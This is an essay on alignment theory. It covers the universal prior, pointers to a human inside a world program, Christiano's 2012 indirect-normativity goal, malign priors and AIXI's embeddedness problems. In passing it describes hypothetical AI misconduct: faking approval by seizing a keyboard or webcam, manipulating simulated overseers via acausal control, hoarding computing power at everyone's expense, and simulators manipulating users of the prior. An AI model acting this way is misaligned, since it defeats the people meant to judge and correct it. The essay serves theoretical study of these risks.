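# Locating humans and their judgments inside a universal-prior world model

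## The universal prior and why people must be found inside it

The universal prior is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible stream of data before any data arrive. It treats each computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1964. No computer can evaluate the rule exactly, but machine learning theorists use it as a model of ideal inference. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, also use it to state one difficulty clearly. An AI that learned this way would model the world as a mixture of programs. If its designers wanted it to serve a particular person, its goal would have to include a pointer, which specifies which part of which program is that person.

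### Programs as hypotheses

In this setting, a program is a string of bits that one fixed universal computer, the reference machine, runs. The complexity of a thing is measured by the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, called its description length or Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. A one-line loop can print the first, which consists entirely of 9s, but the second is random, so any program that prints it must more or less contain it.

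Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, writes the prior as a sum. The probability that the data begin with the string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where p runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To prevent double counting, p qualifies only if removing its last bit would spoil the match. The weights have a simple origin. Someone who fed the machine by tossing a fair coin for every bit would hit upon a given program of length L with probability 2^(−L).

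Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight. If a 300-bit program and a 310-bit program have both correctly printed everything observed so far, the shorter one has 2^10 times the weight, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour. With a 20-bit gap, the odds exceed a million to 1.

Learning from new data means eliminating every program whose output contradicts them. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose a third program, 305 bits long, had also matched the data, so that the odds among the 300-bit, 305-bit and 310-bit programs were 1,024 to 32 to 1. If the next observation contradicts the 300-bit program, the odds between the other two remain 32 to 1. If those two print the same output forever, their odds will never change, however different the worlds they compute.

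Many authors prefer hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite outputs. The weight of such a hypothesis starts at about 2^(−K) and is multiplied by the probability it gave to what then happened. A hypothesis that treats ten bits as fair coin tosses gives them a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its weight falls by the same factor, relative to a hypothesis that correctly predicted all ten with certainty, as if it were ten bits longer.

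### What the error bound covers

The main argument for the universal prior is a theorem about prediction. Suppose a computable random process generates a sequence of bits. The prior's error at each step is the difference between the true probability that the next bit is 1 and the probability the prior gives. Solomonoff showed that the expected sum of the squared errors stays below roughly half of K ln 2, where K is the description length of the process. If K is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347 however long the sequence runs, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero.

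The proof uses a property called dominance: the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction, about 2^(−K), of the probability that the true process gives it. A predictor that kept making large mistakes would eventually give the string less than that.

The theorem's sum runs over the observed sequence, so the bound covers only data that eventually arrive. It guarantees nothing about the inner workings of the programs that survive, or about data that nobody ever collects.

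Suppose a woman named Ana types answers to an AI's questions. The AI stores the questions and answers in a file, and its designers want it to do what Ana would endorse. Solomonoff has a version of the method for such pairs, which bounds the total squared error over every symbol of every answer by K ln 2. Given enough pairs, an ideal predictor would predict Ana's typing extremely well.

That success need not carry over to new subjects. Solomonoff imagines a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then faces questions about linguistics. Its errors rise again. The theorem allows this because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, which permits a larger total error. Similarly, Ana might answer a thousand questions about her travel plans before the AI asks whether it may redesign her city. A question nobody asks her adds no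 term to the sum, although "what Ana would endorse" is largely about such questions.

### A world program carries no labels

A good way to predict Ana's answers, or the feed of a camera pointed at her, may be to compute an entire universe from its physical laws and read the data off at the right spot. A hypothesis that does this is called a world program. Ana is part of the universe it computes, but the AI would have trouble finding her there to consult her, because a world program is only a long series of changes to a computer's memory, and nothing in the memory marks a person, a keyboard or an atom.

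The LessWrong article *ontology identification* illustrates the problem with diamonds, which are a much easier target than a human being. It describes an AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamonds, defined as carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. The AI predicts its webcam's output with programs drawn from the universal prior. The designers know what a program's output bits mean, because those bits have to match the webcam's data, but they know nothing about the format of anything else in the program. Even if the program models the world exactly, down to the atom, there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

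The designers could try to attach the labels beforehand by allowing only hypotheses in a format they understand. Suppose they allow only universes made of classical atoms, with carbon marked as type 6. The real universe runs on quantum mechanics, so no permitted hypothesis describes it directly. The simplest permitted explanation of the data is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The AI would then value type-6 atoms in the universe around that imaginary computer. Having the AI ask its programmers whenever its concepts stop fitting doesn't help either, because it would first have to find the programmers in its model, which is the same problem.

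With Ana in place of diamonds, the instruction "do what Ana would endorse" requires

- a world program that computes a universe containing her;
- an address, which says where and when in that universe to look;
- an extraction rule, a program that takes the state of the simulated world at that address and returns the data of interest, such as the word she typed.

All of these take bits, and a short world program can require a very long address. In an extreme case from Hutter (2009), *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, a tiny program writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete snapshot of our universe, but specifying where the snapshot is takes about as many bits as the snapshot itself. Hutter compares such a theory to a perfect map held by someone who does not know where they are.

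A world program supplies at best something like particles or fields, so the address of a person on Earth must include a rule for finding people among them. This rule takes up most of the address, since 33 bits would single out Ana from a numbered list of the eight billion people alive. The rule must also allow for uncertainty about how an observer's data correspond to physical states, which bridge hypotheses describe. It must allow, too, for programs that produce the right data from inside a simulation whose inhabitants may want to manipulate whoever uses the prior.

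### The person, the report and the judgment

Suppose the AI asks Ana whether to carry out a plan, and she types "no". A pointer might refer to Ana herself, to her report, or to the judgment the report expresses.

Physically, Ana is a body with a brain that persists for decades while its matter and her opinions change. A pointer to her must specify which stretch of that history counts, and whether Ana after a bad night's sleep has the same authority as Ana after a month of thinking the matter over. Her report is only a pair of keystrokes and the bits they leave in a file. Her judgment that the plan is bad presumably has some basis in her brain, but no one knows how to read it off from a list of neurons and their states, let alone from a list of particles.

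In ordinary life these go together so reliably that we rarely distinguish them, but any link between them can fail. Ana may hit the wrong key, misread the question, or type what her employer would like to see. A colleague may be typing in her place. Someone may edit the file after she has gone home, leaving the AI with a report she never made.

The report is the easiest of these to locate, since the AI's own data include a copy of it, but it is also the easiest to fake. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that wants its webcam to show pictures of diamonds and can get them by taking control of the webcam, without any diamonds. An agent that wants the file to read "yes" could likewise take control of Ana's keyboard. A pointer to her brain would be harder to satisfy by such tricks, but the designers would still need a rule for turning a brain into a verdict on a plan. They actually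 want the judgment, which is the hardest to identify, especially since "would endorse" includes judgments that Ana never forms in the one history the world program computes.

### What unlimited computing power removes

Work on this problem usually assumes that the AI has unlimited computation. The history of computer chess shows why this assumption is useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play, on a computer far too large to build. The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* recounts that it took another 47 years, and several new ideas, before the machine Deep Blue beat the world champion. Still, Shannon understood the task in a way that Poe had not. The article places the design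 of a benevolent AI at Poe's stage, because nobody can write down the program even for an impossibly large computer.

Unlimited computing power lets Ana's AI search through all programs, run a universe for billions of years, and inspect every state it passes through. The designer must still specify what the AI should look for in those states. A designer can hide this problem by writing V for "the degree to which Ana endorses the outcome" and telling the AI to maximise V. The article warns against this with the example of a chess theorist who uses a symbol for the ideal goodness of a move and discovers the gap only when writing the part of the program that computes it.

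"Unlimited" also has to mean more than a very fast ordinary computer. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction*, using a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence. One could then build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing whichever next bit it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot be computable. Solomonoff's prior avoids this contradiction because it is incomputable. Successive approximations converge on its predictions, but no one can tell at any stage how close the current approximation is.

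Approximations also lose some of the theorem's protection. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average loss exceeds the ideal by at most a small amount η. The extra error is only on the order of η when averaged over environments according to the prior, but in infinitely many individual environments it can reach the order of η times 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's description in bits. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, that is about a million bits. Any actual person's environment has a description far longer than 30 bits, so a scheme that finds Ana under the ideal prior might not find her under a close approximation.

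### Dependence on the programming language

Description length depends on the reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so description lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg finds this less reassuring than Solomonoff's followers do. The constant matters less and less as a sequence grows if the two machines are fixed, but for any given sequence, one can choose machines that make the gap as large as one likes. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some machine gives it a complexity of 1. They reply that such a machine is absurdly biased and that we should keep to "natural" machines, which can translate one another with short programs, but they have no rigorous definition of a natural machine.

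This dependence on the choice of language is tolerable for prediction, because data keep coming and eventually outweigh a bad start. But when two pointers agree on everything in Ana's file and differ only over what counts as Ana, more data of the same kind will never separate them, so the choice depends on description length alone. Suppose translating between two reasonable languages takes 400 bits in each direction. Switching languages can then shift the difference in length between two candidate pointers by as much as 800 bits, and a difference of ten bits is enough for odds of 1,024 to 1.

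Sterkenburg has a further objection, which matters more for pointers than for forecasts. Solomonoff's method converges because of dominance, and one can define exactly the same family of priors without mentioning short programs. The convergence theorem therefore gives no independent reason to think that simplicity leads to the truth. This is not a problem for forecasters, since the forecasts converge anyway. But someone who picks out Ana as whatever the shortest rule returns is relying on simplicity itself, which the theorem does not justify.

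Solomonoff considered the freedom to choose a machine useful. Researchers can build in what they already know by giving short codes to concepts they expect to need. In principle they could give Ana a code of a few bits, which would make her address very short. But to build that machine, they would first have to write a full definition that picks her out of a universe of particles.

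## Defining a person as the simplest program that fits their recorded behaviour (2011–2012)

The universal prior could supply such a definition without anyone writing it by hand. The designers would record much of what Ana sees and does, then define "Ana" as the shortest program that reproduces her recorded behaviour. The computer scientist Paul Christiano described the dangers of such definitions in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) and used one to build a complete goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The definition works only if the shortest program is a model of Ana, and an argument about physics that Hutter had made a little earlier gives some reason to expect that it would be something else.

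### A theory of everything needs an observer

Physicists' picture of the world has grown from the Earth to the solar system, then to billions of galaxies and, in some theories, to many universes. Hutter argues that this growth eventually reduces predictive power. In Lee Smolin's theory of baby universes, for example, every black hole produces a new universe with its own properties. The collection includes a universe like ours, but the theory cannot predict any measurement until someone specifies which universe we live in. Hutter's extreme example of this loss of predictive power is a program that writes out all the whole numbers.

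Hutter therefore judges theories in pairs. A program q computes a universe, and another program s reads that universe and returns one observer's data. A pair qualifies if its output matches everything the observer has seen so far. The best pair has the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s)

Here q is a world program, and s combines an address with an extraction rule. The lengths of both count, so a theorist can't make a model look simpler by moving complexity from q into s. For example, a geocentric model of the planets gives their positions much as an astronomer on Earth sees them, so its s is short. A heliocentric model needs a longer s to convert from Sun-centred coordinates. If both models were perfectly accurate, the heliocentric one would rank higher only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s.

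The address itself is short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so a 75-bit index is enough to identify the Sun in a list of stars ordered by age. Identifying the Earth among eight planets takes three more bits, and the 33 bits for one person bring the total to 111, not counting the rules for recognising stars, planets and people.

Hutter had in mind observers who want to explain their own data, but the formula can also be applied to a recording of somebody else. The same search then returns a world and a place in it where that recording arises. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, takes a step in this direction by replacing an observer's sensory signals with the state of their whole brain. Damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even when the signals from the eyes stay the same, so the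 signals alone don't characterise the person.

### From a recording to a goal

With Ana as the subject, Christiano's scheme goes like this:

1. The designers record Ana's inputs i₁, …, iₙ (what she sees, hears and reads) and her outputs o₁, …, oₙ (what she says and types). They may add measurements of her brain.
2. They define H as the shortest program h such that h(i₁, …, iₜ) = oₜ for every moment t in the record.
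3. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and time, and connect H to it. H now receives whatever appears on T's screen, and H's outputs are the commands typed into T.
4. They define U as the number that H and T together eventually return. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

T can be defined mathematically without being built, either as a Turing machine with an input tape or by a specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. If H behaves like Ana, it could use T to construct a pleasant place to work, recreate other people as colleagues, and spend centuries working out what a good outcome would be. But one careless command could end this work by starting a computation that never finishes, which would hang the terminal. Stopping every command after a million years would prevent most such accidents, but the scheme depends on eventually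 letting the people inside run computations of any length, which no fixed limit allows.

The AI doesn't have to run H and T either, because it could form reasonable beliefs about U without computing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which a mathematician can define in one line and estimate but has no hope of computing exactly. The AI might infer, for instance, that people who had deliberated for centuries would not reward the torture of human beings.

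An AI can try to increase U, even though U is a fixed mathematical quantity, because the people inside T can simulate our world, including the AI, and return a high number if the AI behaves well. The computation contains a copy of the AI's reasoning, so the copy makes the same decisions as the AI, even though the AI cannot change the computation directly. Decision theorists call this acausal control.

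The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for goals of this kind, which specify how to work out what is good without specifying the answer. Christiano did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue with no caveats or restrictions without obviously bringing about something terrible.

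H is a mathematical object, so the AI can use it as a pointer to Ana's judgment without finding her body in its model of the world. The scheme instead depends on H modelling Ana faithfully, even when its inputs come from T, which resembles nothing in the record.

Christiano thought that the fragility of minds helps this approach, though it might seem to be a problem. A small error in a simulated brain would ruin it, so a slightly wrong simulation soon makes wrong predictions, and observations of the person quickly eliminate it. That seems right for errors that show up in ordinary conversation, but not for errors that appear only at T's terminal.

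### Four programs for one transcript

Several very different programs could reproduce Ana's typing. Xu (2020) lists four in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and the table below gives each a short name.

| Program | What it must contain | How it finds the typing |
|---|---|---|
| Room program: simulates Ana and her surroundings | The detailed state of her brain and the room, and whatever enters later | Easily, since the simulation contains little else |
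| Earth program: simulates the planet | The detailed state of the Earth at some starting time | With an address on one planet |
| Universe program: simulates everything from the beginning of time | The laws of physics and the initial conditions | With an address in all of space and time |
| Host program: simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | The laws and initial conditions of that other universe | With an address for the inhabitants' simulation or its output |

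The room and Earth programs are long because they have to describe complicated starting states. The early universe was much simpler to describe than the Earth is today, so the universe program can begin with a short description and let physics produce the details. It has to run for billions of simulated years, but the universal prior weights programs by length, regardless of running time. More work can even take fewer bits to describe. For example, an instruction to do something 10^100 times is shorter than an instruction to do it some patternless 50-digit number of times. Xu thinks the universe program may well be the shortest that predicts the typing, but warns that the procedure for picking out the typing is probably very complicated.

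The host program need not be longer, even though it includes both our universe and another one. Xu explains why with a joke programming language. The language ignores every letter and digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. It reads quoted text normally, and it has Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to type "exec" once, with each letter repeated ten times, and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks.

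Similarly, the shortest program that produces our universe might be one that runs another universe with very simple laws, in which somebody simulates us. The program's length includes the laws of that outer universe and where to read the output, but not the work its inhabitants do. If those inhabitants altered the output to influence whoever relies on the prior, the program would be a malign hypothesis.

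### An illustrative count

The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres. A brain takes up about 1.3 litres, so the universe has room for roughly 2.7 × 10^83 brain-sized cells, and naming one of them takes 277 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so naming one second takes another 59 bits. The address therefore takes about 336 bits, which is three times Hutter's figure, but it doesn't rely on a rule for recognising stars or people.

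The world program is longer than the address. Hutter guesses that ten pages of code, or about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), would be enough to simulate the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long.

A free-standing model of a brain would be much longer. Leuenberger puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte or more, or at least 8 × 10^15 bits, and expects a randomly assembled mind to need a description of similar size. Even if only a millionth of that affected what Ana types, her model would take 8 billion bits. Leuenberger argues that the brain state of someone who really lived has a far shorter description, consisting of the laws of physics and a program that extracts that state from the history those laws generate. On these figures, the universe program could use a billion bits for its extraction rule and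 still be much shorter than the brain model.

The 336-bit figure rests on several assumptions, most of which matter little. For example, it ignores Ana's motion. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the background radiation left over from the early universe, so her brain crosses a cell of its own size in less than a millionth of a second. Specifying the moment that precisely takes about 22 more bits, and reading a whole day of her typing requires a rule that tracks her position.

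The universe is also probably larger than the part we can observe. Each doubling of its volume adds one bit to the address, so a universe 10^100 times larger would add 332 bits. The cells of an infinite universe can't be numbered equally, so the address would need a rule that favours some places over others. Changing the reference machine could also move the totals by hundreds of bits, but none of these changes comes close to billions of bits.

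Leuenberger assumes a deterministic universe for simplicity, and Hutter treats random noise as a separate ingredient that a complete theory must specify. If physics is random, the laws and initial conditions don't guarantee that there is a brain at the address. Every fair coin toss that had to fall a certain way for Ana to exist and type what she typed then adds one bit to the description. The description is just as long if physics branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every outcome happens in some branch. The world program computes all the branches without needing extra bits, but the address has to specify which one Ana is in.

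Nobody has a good estimate of how many such events there were. If there were ten billion, the universe program would be longer than the 8-billion-bit model of Ana's brain. The brain model also has to include the accidents that shaped Ana herself, but it can leave out those that were needed only for a planet and a human species to appear at that spot. An address that located people by a search instead of by coordinates could leave out some of this information, but it would need a rule for recognising people.

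A fifth program could fit the record without modelling a brain. It would predict ordinary English text and store a correction wherever Ana departs from the prediction. With a good text predictor, the corrections might take about one bit per character. If the universe program needs a million bits for its extraction rule, its total is about 1.16 million, even without counting any bits for chance. For a transcript of 300,000 characters, or about 50,000 words, the text predictor could easily be shorter. H would then be a fluent imitation that contained nothing of Ana except the stored corrections. To rule this out, the designers would need a very long record or a great deal of brain data.

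### The hazards of 2011 and their repairs

Christiano had already seen that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist mainly of that description and will isolate nothing about the human.

The questions Ana read during the recording are events in the universe, so the universe program computes them along with her answers. It can therefore match the whole record while ignoring the inputs the designers supply. If the designers connected H to T, with T's screen as the input, the program would keep returning whatever Ana typed next in real history, such as an email to her sister. To answer a new question, it would need an additional rule for changing what Ana sees inside the simulated universe and working out what follows. That rule would make the program longer, and matching the record doesn't require it.

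The record may also come from an experiment that someone else controls. An agent with far greater resources than Ana could be simulating her and running the experiment in advance to learn what she will say. If the agent can also change her surroundings, it can determine the results without her noticing. The designers' record would then be accurate, but the shortest program that produces it might be a model of the agent rather than of Ana, which would be a case of capture.

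The subject may also reason about the people who want to model them. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of every computation that mirrors its own reasoning. A TDT agent that realised others were trying to define it from its behaviour could shape that behaviour to influence them. A person could attempt this without a special decision theory. If Ana knew that a model of her was going to steer an AI, she might change how she behaved while being recorded to influence what the AI did.

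Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity, or a more specific model of computation, might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution for all of them. An obvious fix to try is penalizing running time, since simulating a universe takes so long. A common version adds one bit each time the running time doubles. By one physicist's estimate, the observable universe has performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. If the reference machine can carry out those operations directly, the penalty is about 399 bits, hardly more than the address. But if the machine is an ordinary computer, the number of steps needed to simulate quantum physics grows exponentially with the number of particles, as far as anyone knows. The penalty would then be something like 10^80 bits, which would eliminate the universe program. The identity of H would thus depend on whether the designers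 had chosen a quantum computer as their reference machine.

A limit on memory is a cruder restriction. A program limited to a few petabytes can't hold a simulated Earth, let alone a universe. But the limit has to leave room for an accurate model of Ana, and the shortest program that fits may be either the text predictor or an intelligent agent with purposes of its own. Specifying an intelligent agent with a reason to invent an efficient method for predicting a human could take fewer bits than writing out the method itself.

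Christiano later said that other methods had mostly replaced the scheme's model of a person in a box, and that the model had never really been necessary. The plan to find out what someone would conclude under favourable conditions remained, and it still requires some way of specifying the person.

### Whether the AI could influence the people in its own goal

When the 2012 scheme appeared, some of the discussion took the model of Ana for granted and asked what the AI might do to it. Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, worried about acausal control. The scheme relies on a copy of the AI's reasoning inside the computation that produces U. An AI could use that copy to influence the hypothetical people to settle on a definition of success that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the people simulate the AI to see how it would respond to a draft of their definition. If the AI expects this,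 it has a reason to behave in the simulation in whatever way will make them choose an easier definition. Dai thought this might be a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the people produce.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that the AI can't control people who don't listen to it. Safety researchers had long discussed how to keep a dangerous AI from getting out of a box. Nesov saw the hypothetical people as facing the reverse problem of keeping the AI from getting in. On this view, their program should take no input and hand over its result blindly, and they should avoid running a copy of the AI for the same reasons they should avoid running any other unsafe AI.

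Christiano answered that the people would want to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. If the number they returned did not depend on the AI's actions, the AI would have no reason to choose one action over another. Nesov then said that the AI should be able to affect the value it maximises, but not the researchers who define how to calculate that value. Dai suspected that Christiano saw this separation only as a precaution, which the people inside might change or drop once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

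Nesov's separation seems sound while the researchers work in isolation. But eventually their calculation has to include what the AI does in our world, and the AI arranges part of what they see there. Before that, they would have to find our world by searching possible universes for the one that contains the AI and the people it affects. This is the pointer problem again, though they would have centuries to work on it. Nesov doubted that they could do this with a self-contained description of the world, and thought any solution would have to include the process of making observations.

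A related objection concerned people's selfish values. Suppose Ana's considered view is that her own welfare matters more than a stranger's. When H reaches the same view, "my own welfare" means H's welfare. The people inside the computation might therefore direct the AI to benefit them instead of the people they were modelled on. U would then leave Ana out even if H modelled her perfectly.

Another objection was that an AI might not be able to reason about U from its definition alone. The designers could replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but that no practical computation can reverse. With unlimited computing power, the definition would be as good as before, because an exhaustive search would recover the data. People who knew where the code came from would still expect U to be low if the AI tortured anyone. An AI with ordinary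 computing power and only the formal definition could not reach that conclusion, and raw brain scans might be almost as opaque to it. Christiano replied that the AI could use people's existing models of one another, or simply ask them. The critic answered that nobody knows how to ask such a question formally, since nobody has a formal definition of torture.

This last problem disappears if computing power is unlimited, but it would matter for any AI that people actually built. Until such an AI had worked out what U rewards, it might gather as much computing power as it could to find out, at the expense of everyone alive.

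### Leaving the work to emulated people

Mitchell Porter rejected the whole approach, objecting that it leaves the real problem, finding out what human beings value, to simulated researchers and assumes they will solve it. Porter parodied the plan as a program with two imaginary functions that hide everything difficult. One makes a causal model of a researcher, and the other asks the model to solve the problem of building a friendly AI.

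Porter wanted researchers to study the human decision procedure directly. Neuroscientists would establish how people make choices. Philosophers and decision theorists would then work out how that procedure would look if it met its own standards, and engineers would build the result into an AI. Porter's example was *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. Someone who wanted to build an AI friendly to these worms would first work out the worm's decision procedure and then decide how to combine the interests of many worms. Porter saw no reason in principle to treat humans differently, although the work would be far harder.

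Defenders replied that nobody would have to emulate anyone. The AI would need only a definition and some probable beliefs about what follows from it, just as people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow. They also said they had a workable approach to the indirect problem and knew of none for the direct one. This is a reasonable defence of asking a model for the answer, but it doesn't explain how to get the model. One defender acknowledged that it was unclear how to separate the human from the rest of the world, and expected clever tricks to solve this. The hazards Christiano described suggest that such tricks would have to do more than change how the prior measures simplicity.

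*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that some of the scheme's seemingly technical decisions are ethical ones. One is whether to include hunger in the model, since it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed but is also part of how they come to care about the suffering of others. The designers must also choose whose brain to use and how long to let it think. Small differences in such choices could lead to very different values of U after centuries of deliberation. These choices would matter less if some moral truth were so conspicuous that almost any careful thinker would eventually find it. The essay allows for that possibility but considers it too uncertain to stake the future on.

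Unlimited computing power removes some of these decisions, since an exact physical copy of Ana would get hungry without anyone programming it to. But T supplies only a screen and a keyboard, so the designers would have to invent a room, a body and a supply of food for the copy. They could not learn from the record of Ana's behaviour which kind of room brings out the judgments she would stand by.

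## Bridge hypotheses and naturalized induction (2013–2015)

Christiano's scheme starts from a finished recording of what Ana saw and typed. It doesn't explain how an AI should connect its data with its model of physics. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on that connection. They mainly studied how an AI could find itself in its world model, but finding Ana there poses much the same difficulty.

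They called their problem naturalized induction, and Rob Bensinger wrote the main series of essays about it. His *Naturalized Induction* (2020) describes the goal as an algorithm that learns from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about.

### Why physics needs a bridge

Suppose a world program describes the AI's camera perfectly, down to the voltage on every wire. The AI's data are a list such as "green, green, red". Until a further rule specifies which voltages count as green, the program predicts nothing about that list, and no observation could confirm or refute its physics.

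In Hutter's pairs of programs, s supplies this rule. Bensinger wanted the agent to treat such rules as bridge hypotheses, which it would weigh and revise like its beliefs about physics. Designers don't know for certain how a sensor's readings arise from physics, so a fixed rule they built in might be wrong. Even a correct one would become false if someone damaged or replaced the sensor.

### Two theories of Cai's world

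Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees only cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai starts by assuming that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, grey or black and changes according to fixed laws that depend on its neighbours. Cai sees four colours at a time and attributes them to the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is complicated. A grey tile swaps shades with any white tile next to it, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

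Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping law, so its physics is much simpler. Its bridge adds one rule to A's, that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In the table, the bottom row and Cai's own tile are always black, and any tile not mentioned is white.

| Moment | Colours seen (south, west, north, east) | World according to A | World according to B |
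|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | east grey, north black | east and north grey |
| 4 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-east and north-west grey |

The hypotheses differ on the color of the northern tile at moment 3. A needs an extra law to turn it black, whereas B leaves it grey and makes an exception in the bridge. Under A, the world has returned to its state at moment 2, so Cai will next see yellow in the west. Under B, the western tile is about to turn grey, so Cai will next see magenta.

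Until then, a simplicity prior has to rank hypotheses by total length, as with Hutter's pairs. Suppose A needs 60 bits for its physics and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 30 for each. B is ten bits shorter in total, so the prior favours it by 1,024 to 1. But if the designers thought that bridges ought to be simple and counted each bridge bit twice, A would be ten bits shorter and the odds would be reversed. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) lists the risk of choosing the wrong penalty as one reason a permanent division between physical and bridge hypotheses is awkward.

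If A is true, B is wrong about both the laws and the northern tile, and the exception in its bridge hides both mistakes. A more complicated bridge could hide much more. Bensinger imagines a theory in which the universe is a single apricot and each of its atoms has a separate bridge to some complex experience. At the other extreme, a theory that allows only very simple bridges would describe a physical world full of objects shaped like the agent's sensations.

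Counting total length works against the apricot hypothesis, because its bridge has to contain nearly all of the agent's data. It is less reliable against small exceptions like B's, which add only a few bits.

### AIXI's fixed bridge

The standard example of an agent without bridge hypotheses is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining the universal prior with planning. At each step t, AIXI sends the environment an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. It chooses its action by the rule

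aₜ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here m is the last step whose reward counts, and the sums and maxima alternate over the possible percepts and actions up to step m. The weight ξ is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under the universal prior.

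AIXI's bridge is fixed. Its percept at step t is whatever the environment program prints at that step, and its actions enter the program from outside. This makes AIXI a Cartesian agent, named after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such agents must also be larger than their environments.

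The best-known objection to AIXI is that it might destroy the hardware it runs on, for example by dropping an anvil on it to see what happens, because none of its hypotheses describes the end of its own computation. One could add programs that stop producing percepts, and count the stop as death, with zero reward from then on. But every step AIXI survives counts against the programs that would have stopped by then. Its estimate of the risk of death on its current course therefore shrinks toward zero, whatever the true risk, although it may still expect a high risk from actions it has never tried.

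Under this version of death, whether AIXI avoids or seeks it also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dying can only lose reward. But if the designers subtract 1 from every reward, zero becomes the best possible score, and AIXI has a reason to seek death.

Changes short of destruction cause more trouble. Someone might edit the AI's code, erase part of its memory or give it a faster processor. AIXI can predict the resulting changes in its percepts, but its formula assumes that the same rule will always determine its actions, so it can't compare the decisions it would make on a damaged processor to those it would make on a better one.

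Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that the problem is this Cartesian design, not AIXI's uncomputability. Hutter's computable version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps per turn. AIXI-tl itself needs about t × 2^l steps per turn, which is more than 10^300 times t when l = 1,000. So none of the programs it considers can run long enough to compute a world containing AIXI-tl.

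### Soares's induction problem

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), MIRI researcher Nate Soares tries to state exactly what a better agent would have to do. He begins with Solomonoff's prediction problem, which requires a set of possible environments, a way to score an agent in each, and a weighting of the environments.

The environments are all Turing machines that print bits. If machine M prints the bit Mₜ at time t, and agent A had given a probability of Aₜ that this bit would be 1, then A's score is

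S(A, M) = Σₜ [Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ)]

With logarithms to base 2, an agent that gave 1 a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.15 points if the bit is 1 and 3.3 points if it is 0. The overall score weights each machine by its length ⟨M⟩:

SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) S(A, M)

Solomonoff's method is the ideal solution. Soares wanted a comparable formula for an agent computed by its environment, but found that all three components were missing.

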